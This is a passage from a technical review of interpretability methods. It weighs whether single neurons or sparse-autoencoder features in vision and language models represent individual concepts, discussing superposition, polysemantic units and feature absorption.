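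The outlining task favours combinations of units, even when they are tested on held-out images. One unit's mask covers 0.5% of the pixels, but 16 units can cover up to 8%. Fong and Vedaldi also calculated the IoU only over images that contain the concept, so marking pixels in other images doesn't lower the score. As with the thresholds in *GAN Dissection*, a lower activation threshold could let a single unit mark more of a large concept and score much higher.

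The learned combinations improved on single units by a factor of two to four in networks trained with human labels, and five to six in self-supervised ones. A better threshold for the single unit might therefore have removed much of the difference in the label-trained networks. The detection task is a fairer comparison in this respect, because it fits a new cutoff even when it uses only one unit. But that unit is the one with the largest weight in the full combination, which may not be the best unit on its own.

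Fong and Vedaldi also counted how many concepts shared the same best unit. In conv1, about 15% of units were the best match for at least 20 concepts. Some sharing was unavoidable, since every concept has a best unit, however poor the match, and conv1 averaged 10.7 concepts per unit. Many units in the later layers were not the best match for any concept.

For 82% of concepts in conv5, units with a higher individual IoU still tended to get a larger positive weight in the combination. Network Dissection may therefore be better at listing the units that contribute to a concept than at finding the one place where the network stores it.

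### Units with unrelated meanings

Unit 66 in conv5 matched sheep, horses and cows, and seemed to respond to the torso of a farm animal, which is arguably a single concept that Broden has no name for. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit that is harder to explain this way. Unit 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to activate it showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no shape common to all three.

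Other networks also have units that respond to unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two that Dreyer and others found in ResNet50 in 2024. One responds to lipstick and wild boars, the other to hedge mazes and toy terriers.

A unit like this can easily pass the IoU cutoff. Suppose a unit's mask completely covers $n$ equally large, non-overlapping concepts and nothing else. The mask is $n$ times the size of each concept, so its IoU with each is $1/n$. With three concepts, the IoU is 0.33, higher than the best score on the *Network Dissection* project page. The unit could respond to 24 unrelated concepts and still count as a detector for any of them.

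Real units usually miss much of a concept's area. A unit that marked only a fifth of each of three concepts would still have an IoU of 0.14 with each, higher than the 0.09 of the airplane unit in VGG-16, but its label would name only one of the three.

Olah and colleagues are nevertheless among the main defenders of meaningful units. After thousands of hours of studying neurons, they believe that the typical neuron, or in some cases another direction, is understandable. Freiesleben treats them as holding that single units store concepts, but their stated claim is broader. They say that features correspond to directions, which are often but not always single units. A feature here is any property the network represents, whether or not people have a word for it.

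Researchers who argue for single units have their best case in a family of curve detectors in an early layer of InceptionV1. They drew curves with different angles and curvatures, and each unit responded strongly only near its own angle. When they rotated an image, one unit's activity faded as its neighbour's rose. They also worked out from the network's weights how the units detect curves, then set weights by hand to do the same and got units that behaved much like the originals.

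Olah and colleagues also found a unit in layer mixed4c that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such unit, and the car feature is instead spread over several units that mainly detect dogs. The earlier car unit suggests that the network can tell cars from dogs before it mixes them. Olah and colleagues propose that this sharing frees units for other purposes, and that later layers can still separate the two features as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

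### Why rare features can share a unit

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this idea in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to understand completely. Each network receives a list of made-up features, compresses it into fewer numbers and is trained to restore the original list. A feature has a value of 0 when it is absent and a random value between 0 and 1 when it is present.

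The simplest case has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and one number, $h$, to store them in. The network can put them at opposite ends of the scale:

$$h = x_1 - x_2, \qquad \hat{x}_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h), \qquad \hat{x}_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$$

If only the first feature is present, with a value of 0.8, then $h$ is 0.8 and the network recovers (0.8, 0) exactly. If only the second is present, at 0.3, then $h$ is −0.3 and the network recovers (0, 0.3). If both are present at those values, $h$ is 0.5 and the network returns (0.5, 0), so both values are off by 0.3.

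Alternatively, the network can give $h$ to the first feature and always guess the average for the second. Let $p$ be the probability that a feature is present. If the two features are independent and equally important, the expected squared errors are

$$\text{shared: } \frac{p^2}{3} \qquad\qquad \text{dedicated: } \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}$$

Sharing causes errors only when both features are present, which happens with probability $p^2$. Sharing gives the smaller error when $p$ is below 4/7, or about 57%. At $p = 0.1$, the error is 0.003 with sharing and 0.031 without, but if both features are always present, the error is four times as large with sharing. If the second feature matters only a tenth as much as the first, sharing is better only when $p$ is below 16%, because representing the minor feature adds errors on the important one. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on this problem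 and found an abrupt switch between the two solutions.

In this example $h$ can be negative, unlike the output of a ReLU unit. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks with five ReLU units and ten features, with each feature 75% as important as the one before. The table shows the best of 1,000 networks trained at each level of sparsity.

| Probability that a feature is present | Dedicated units | Shared units | Features stored in the shared units |
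|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 0 | – |
| 20% to 50% | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 15% | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 12% | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 5% to 8% | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 4% or less | 0 | 5 | 10, each as a pair of units |

The same layer can therefore have both dedicated and shared units. In the second row, the dedicated units represent the three most important features. In the last row, each feature corresponds to a pair of units. Five units form ten pairs, and each unit belongs to four of them. If a unit were equally active for its four features and these were equally common, its IoU with each would be about 0.25. All five units would qualify as detectors, but no single unit's activation would identify which feature was present.

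The features in these experiments are independent, and the network's only task is to copy them. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" what generalises to real networks. This caution also applies to the lower rows, which may seem closer to real networks because most concepts in photographs are rare.

Polysemantic units may also have other causes. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and others showing that noise or regularisation (a penalty that keeps a network simple) can produce them by accident, even when the network has enough units for its features. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* emphasises that the choice of axes is partly arbitrary. Three features in a layer of three units could lie along perpendicular directions that don't coincide with the units. Every unit would then look polysemantic without any superposition.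 A rotation could separate these features completely, which would be impossible if there were more features than units.

### Dedicated and shared neurons in language models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found both neurons dedicated to a single feature and neurons that respond to several unrelated features in seven language models from the Pythia family. They tested more than 100 features with sparse probes, which are classifiers that can read only $k$ neurons. If a probe can detect a feature with $k = 1$, a single neuron carries most of the information about it.

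The shared neurons were mostly in early layers. One test was for neurons that respond to one of 21 compound terms, such as "social security", but not to either of its words in other combinations. Many neurons that seemed almost perfect on the test data also responded to a wide variety of unrelated phrases in a larger collection of text, sometimes more strongly than to the compound term.

Three of these neurons in the same layer responded to "social security", but each also responded to different other phrases. Adding their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the text, because no other phrase activated all three strongly. This is the same solution as in the toy model, but with groups of three neurons instead of pairs.

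In the middle layers, some neurons seemed to have only one meaning. One responded to the word "return" in code written in Go but not in other programming languages. Another responded to French text. Switching off a French neuron in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, increased the model's prediction error on French by 8% and barely affected other text. In the largest model, which has about 524,000, switching off one French neuron increased the error by only 0.2%. The largest model may have more neurons for French, so a neuron can be dedicated to a concept even if switching it off has little effect.

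Gurnee and colleagues point out that when several neurons detect a concept better than one does, the concept may be in superposition, or it may be a combination of simpler ones. A model could recognise living female footballers with one neuron for "living", one for "female" and one for "football". A probe would need all three, yet each neuron would have a single clear meaning. The same ambiguity affects *Net2Vec*, where a combination of 16 units for "horse" might consist of good detectors for legs, manes and grass. *Net2Vec* therefore shows that one unit is seldom the best available description of a Broden concept, but not that the units lack clear meanings of their own.

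### Directions from clusters of images

Two studies of vision models looked for better directions without a list of concepts. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, recorded a 256-unit layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10. They used k-means to group images with similar activity patterns and took the average pattern of each group as a direction. They scored each unit or direction by how similar its five most activating images looked to another vision model. These scores agreed only moderately with people's judgements (AUC of at most 0.71, where 0.5 is chance).

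The cluster directions scored higher than the units and were also more predictable in tests with moderately activating images. A focus on top images alone would not explain the second result. But clustering starts from images that the network represents similarly, so the top images for a cluster direction are likely to look coherent whatever the direction means. Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion they found in BERT to the same kind of similarity.

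Klindt and colleagues also found that cluster directions scored higher than units in untrained networks, so a higher score doesn't show that training stored a concept along a direction. Comparing the advantage before and after training would show how much of it came from training.

Their test of pairs gives some support to the view that single units represent concepts. They added the activities of every pair of units in the layer and compared the sum with the more interpretable unit of the pair. Most sums were less interpretable, but a sizeable minority were more interpretable. The most interpretable units gained least from being paired, as one would expect if some units have a clear meaning and others hold only part of one.

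O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, took the 100 images that most activated a given unit of the image classifier Inception V3. They grouped these images by the activity of all 2,048 units in the layer, then averaged the activity within each group to get a direction. The images for unit 35 split into apples and sports fields, while those for unit 16, which showed elliptical shapes, formed a single group.

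The number of concepts found for a unit depends on a setting for how different two groups must be to remain separate. At one value, unit 1 had two concepts, underwater scenes and scuba divers, and at a higher value it had one. O'Mahony and colleagues present this as a way for users to choose how finely to divide concepts, but it also means that a threshold can change whether a unit counts as polysemantic, just as it can change whether a unit counts as a detector. Apples and sports fields, however, are much harder to merge into one sensible concept.

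In the human test, eight people always picked out the image that didn't belong in a set, and they agreed with the proposed labels 97% of the time. The test was small and used only the images that scored highest along each direction.

*Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes another approach, PURE, which separates a unit's meanings by the circuits, or groups of connected units, that produce its activity. If one set of earlier units activates unit 35 for apples and another set activates it for sports fields, researchers can treat it as two units. Separate circuits are better evidence of two meanings than a difference between images, because they show how the network computes the unit's activity.

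### How to recognise a dedicated unit

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that individual neurons often respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Another review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), reports this for most neurons in modern language models, but adds that neurons with a single meaning can exist in the same layers, perhaps for the most important or frequent features. Someone who labels a unit "airplane" can therefore accept that most concepts are distributed and still claim that this unit is an exception, but they need evidence about that particular unit to support the claim.

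Ruling out a second meaning is the hardest part. If something else activates the unit once in ten million words, researchers need about 30 million randomly chosen words for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. One of Gurnee and colleagues' neurons detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1-score above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the others were section headings, which were too rare in the random comparison text to lower the score. Gurnee and colleagues recommend searching specifically in text where the supposed concept should be absent. For an airplane unit, researchers would look at its strongest activations in photographs of kitchens, animals and so on, one subject at a time.

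A unit's input weights can suggest meanings that aren't apparent from the images. A dedicated airplane unit should get its input mainly from units for wings, fuselages and similar parts, so strong input from units for fur would suggest a second meaning. Olah and colleagues checked their curve detectors this way and found no sign of another cause, but they couldn't explain many of the smaller weights and did not rule out a rare second trigger.

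A fairer version of the *Net2Vec* comparison would use the single unit's own best threshold for "airplane", then measure how much adding other units improves the result on new images. If the other units added almost nothing, the single unit would carry nearly all the information about airplanes that such a combination can extract from the layer. If they added a lot, the unit could still be dedicated to airplanes, because several noisy airplane detectors are more accurate together than any one of them.

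Whether a unit represents one concept also depends on how broadly researchers define the concept. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to both cats and dogs, which has one meaning if the concept is "mammal" and two if the concepts are species. The paper therefore compares groups of units instead of classifying each one. It predicts that as models grow, neurons with counterparts in other models become more selective relative to the rest. If that holds, units that recur across independently trained networks would be good first candidates in a search for units dedicated to one concept, though they could still be polysemantic.

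## Whether features found by sparse autoencoders avoid the problem

Rotating a layer's axes cannot separate more features than the layer has units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids this limit by learning a dictionary of more directions than the layer has units. It represents each pattern of activity as a sum of a few of those directions.

### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer

Let $x$ be the activity of a layer's units on one input. An encoder turns $x$ into a longer list of numbers, $z$, most of which are zero. A decoder then turns $z$ back into an approximation of $x$:

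$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each number in $z$ is the activation of one SAE feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction in the layer. The original network stays as it is, while training adjusts the SAE to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises feature activity. Raising $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. Some newer versions drop the second term and keep only the $k$ largest activations for each input. Researchers also choose the dictionary size, which is often 16 to 64 times the number of units.

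Bricken and others applied SAEs to a small language model in 2023, hoping to replace polysemantic neurons with features that have one meaning each. They conjectured that a large enough dictionary might contain the network's "true features", according to Leask, Bussmann and colleagues in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). Early dictionaries had features for DNA sequences and legal terminology, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues recount in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). An SAE needs no list of concepts, so it can find patterns that nobody thought to annotate.

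The features still need names, and researchers usually choose them as they do for units, by looking at the inputs that activate a feature most. Unlike units, which are part of the network itself, the features also depend on the settings a researcher chooses for the autoencoder. Leask and colleagues cite a feature that Bricken and others found for base64, a way of encoding data as text. In a larger dictionary, it split into three features, including one for letters and one for digits.

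### Are SAE features clearer than units?

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained SAEs on the part of CLIP that processes images. They scored each unit and feature by how similar its activating images are. A second vision model measures the similarity $s_{nm}$ of images $n$ and $m$, and the pair's weight is the product of the two activations, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

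$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m}$$

The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. With that formula, a feature that is active on few images could not reach the reported scores of up to 1.

In CLIP's last layer, the original units had an average score of 0.0135. SAEs with no more features than the layer has units averaged 0.12 or 0.16, depending on the type of SAE, so the gain did not require a larger dictionary. When people saw the top 16 images for each of two units or features, they picked the higher-scoring one as more focused 79% of the time.

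The gap between units and features is hard to interpret because the measure barely distinguishes one CLIP unit from another. The units' scores had a standard deviation of only 0.0002. They probably vary so little because the units' activations can be negative and are rarely near their minimum, so ordinary images keep a sizeable weight after rescaling.

Suppose 1% of images show parrots, two parrot images have a similarity of 0.6, and any other pair has a similarity of 0.01. A feature with a rescaled activation of 1 on parrots and 0 elsewhere scores 0.6. A unit with a rescaled activation of 1 on parrots and 0.5 elsewhere scores about 0.01, although its top images are also all parrots. Keeping only each unit's strongest activations and setting the rest to zero before scoring would make the comparison fairer.

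The sparsity setting also has a large effect on the score. The table shows SAEs with different average numbers of active features per image.

| Active features per image | Variance reconstructed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 |

The clearest features come from the SAE that loses the most information about the layer. A researcher who reports only the average score could raise it by discarding more of the network's activity.

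### Clear features from random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether clear features require a trained network. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models of several sizes and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They had a language model explain 100 features per SAE and scored the explanations with a marked-word test like the one Chen examined.

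In many settings, especially with larger models, explanations of sparse autoencoder features scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. Scores fell almost to chance in a control that gave each word a new random input vector every time it appeared.

The control suggests that random networks do so well because they still receive the same input vector each time a word such as "short" appears in the text, so an SAE can find a feature that responds to that word. The label "short" would then be correct, but it would describe the text more than anything the network had learned. Consistent with this, features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while features from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

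Heap and colleagues say some SAE features clearly reflect learned computation, and they do not conclude that SAEs fail on trained networks. They cite two studies in which training made a difference, one on one-layer language models and one on chess. Their result means that a good explanation score does not establish that a feature comes from training.

Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the network intact and restricted what the SAE could learn. Using Google's language model Gemma 2 2B, they compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds. The first had fixed random directions, and the second had a random encoder. In the third, directions could change as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

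| SAE | Variance reconstructed | Accuracy of explanations | Accuracy at detecting a concept with one feature | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.88 | – | up to 0.78 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.58 | – | 0.70 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.60 | – | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The first column covers one type of SAE, and the other columns cover another type. The editing score measures whether changing SAE features can, for example, change the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan while its answer for which language Parisians speak remains French.

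Korznikov and colleagues say that the restricted SAEs match the fully trained ones, but the restricted version that comes closest is also the least random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in a layer of 2,304 units typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so these SAEs could learn a great deal. The two fully frozen versions are better controls, and they were clearly worse at reconstruction and editing.

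The fixed-direction SAE nevertheless did as well as the trained one at detecting a concept with a single feature. It could still learn when each feature should be active, and with 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. Picking the best feature from a large dictionary therefore creates the same selection problem as picking the best concept from a long list.

They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four SAE types reconstructed 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the most common ones. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of activations per input, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9% and the others almost none. How an SAE enforces sparsity can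 therefore affect whether it finds the right features, even when its reconstructions look good.

### Different dictionaries for the same network

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find one canonical set of features, meaning a unique and complete set whose members cannot be broken down further. They compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for the same layer of GPT-2. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the 768-feature dictionary. One of these was a feature for the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstructions, so it had missed information.

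Larger dictionaries can create a different problem by using a single feature for a combination of concepts. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can describe a blue square with two active features, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine features can give each combination of colour and shape its own feature, so it needs only one active feature to describe the same square. The sparsity penalty favours the nine-feature dictionary, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

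To look for features that combine simpler ones, researchers trained a second SAE on the feature directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into parts such as scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the parts it finds depend on its own dictionary size.

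"Einstein" may still be an accurate label for a feature that responds only to Einstein, but the experiment challenges the idea that SAE features are the network's basic components. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

Two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same data, can find different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

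By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on one layer of Pythia 160M, shared 42% of them. For a larger model, Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in one had no match in any of the other eight. The 0.7 cutoff is also a threshold, but it is easier to justify than the 0.04 cutoff for IoU because the similarities fell into a high group and a low group.

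A feature that appears in only one SAE can still have a clear meaning. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less. This counts against the idea that the network has more features than any dictionary can hold and each SAE finds a different selection, because larger dictionaries should then overlap more. Larger dictionaries may instead divide the same activity in different ways.

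SAEs trained with the penalty in the formula above were more stable than those that keep the $k$ largest activations, and longer training increased the overlap. Features shared by more SAEs also tended to have better explanations. It is therefore useful to check whether a feature recurs across SAEs, although one that doesn't may still be real.

### A feature that misses plain instances of its concept

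Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for features that track the first letter of a word. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a feature seemed to mean "starts with S" and had an F1-score of 0.81, equivalent to an IoU of 0.68. But it was inactive on "short", a word the model could spell. A separate feature for "short" was active instead.

The sparsity penalty can cause this. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ the direction for "short", and suppose they are perpendicular and have length 1. The obvious dictionary uses both features for "short":

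$$x = 1 \cdot s + 1 \cdot t, \qquad \text{penalty} = 2\lambda$$

Another dictionary keeps $s$ for other words and merges the two directions for "short":

$$x = \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{s + t}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \text{penalty} = 1.41\lambda$$

Both reconstruct $x$ perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favours it. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. In a small simulation, an SAE recovered four independent features perfectly, but absorption appeared when one feature could occur only with another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together.

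Many human concepts are subsets of others. Every airplane is a vehicle, so a "vehicle" feature could be inactive on airplanes if the dictionary also had an airplane feature. Its top images would show cars and buses, and would not reveal that it misses airplanes.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Sparser SAEs tended to have first-letter features with high purity and low coverage, while less sparse ones had the reverse. Changing the sparsity therefore trades misses against false alarms, much as changing the activation threshold does for a unit. No SAE feature recognised first letters as well as a simple classifier trained on the whole layer.

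### Changing features to test their role

Absorption leaves the information in the network, as a causal test of the "short" feature showed. Switching that feature off reduced the model's tendency to name S as the first letter far more than switching off any other feature did. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction before switching the feature off, the effect was no longer significant. The model was using first-letter information through a feature whose label did not mention first letters.

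Other causal tests provide less evidence about individual labels. The editing test that Korznikov and colleagues used trains a mask to select which features to change, so a well-chosen group can score high even if its features are poorly labeled.

Pach and colleagues changed one feature at a time in LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP. Raising a "pencil" feature turned a love poem into one about pencils. In a larger test, they gave LLaVA a blank image, set one of 1,000 features to a high value and asked for a one-word description. The similarity between the answer and the images that most activated the feature rose from 0.212 to 0.259. Random pairs of images and class names averaged 0.185, and correct pairs averaged 0.283.

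This is good evidence that the features can influence the output in the direction their top images suggest. Pushing CLIP's own units or random directions equally far would show whether SAE features do this better. Forcing a feature to a high value does not show that the model relies on it at ordinary values. Researchers could test that by removing a "pencil" feature, with the same kind of control as for the 37 airplane units. They would also need to check whether other features had absorbed part of the concept, since the model could still recognise pencils through them.
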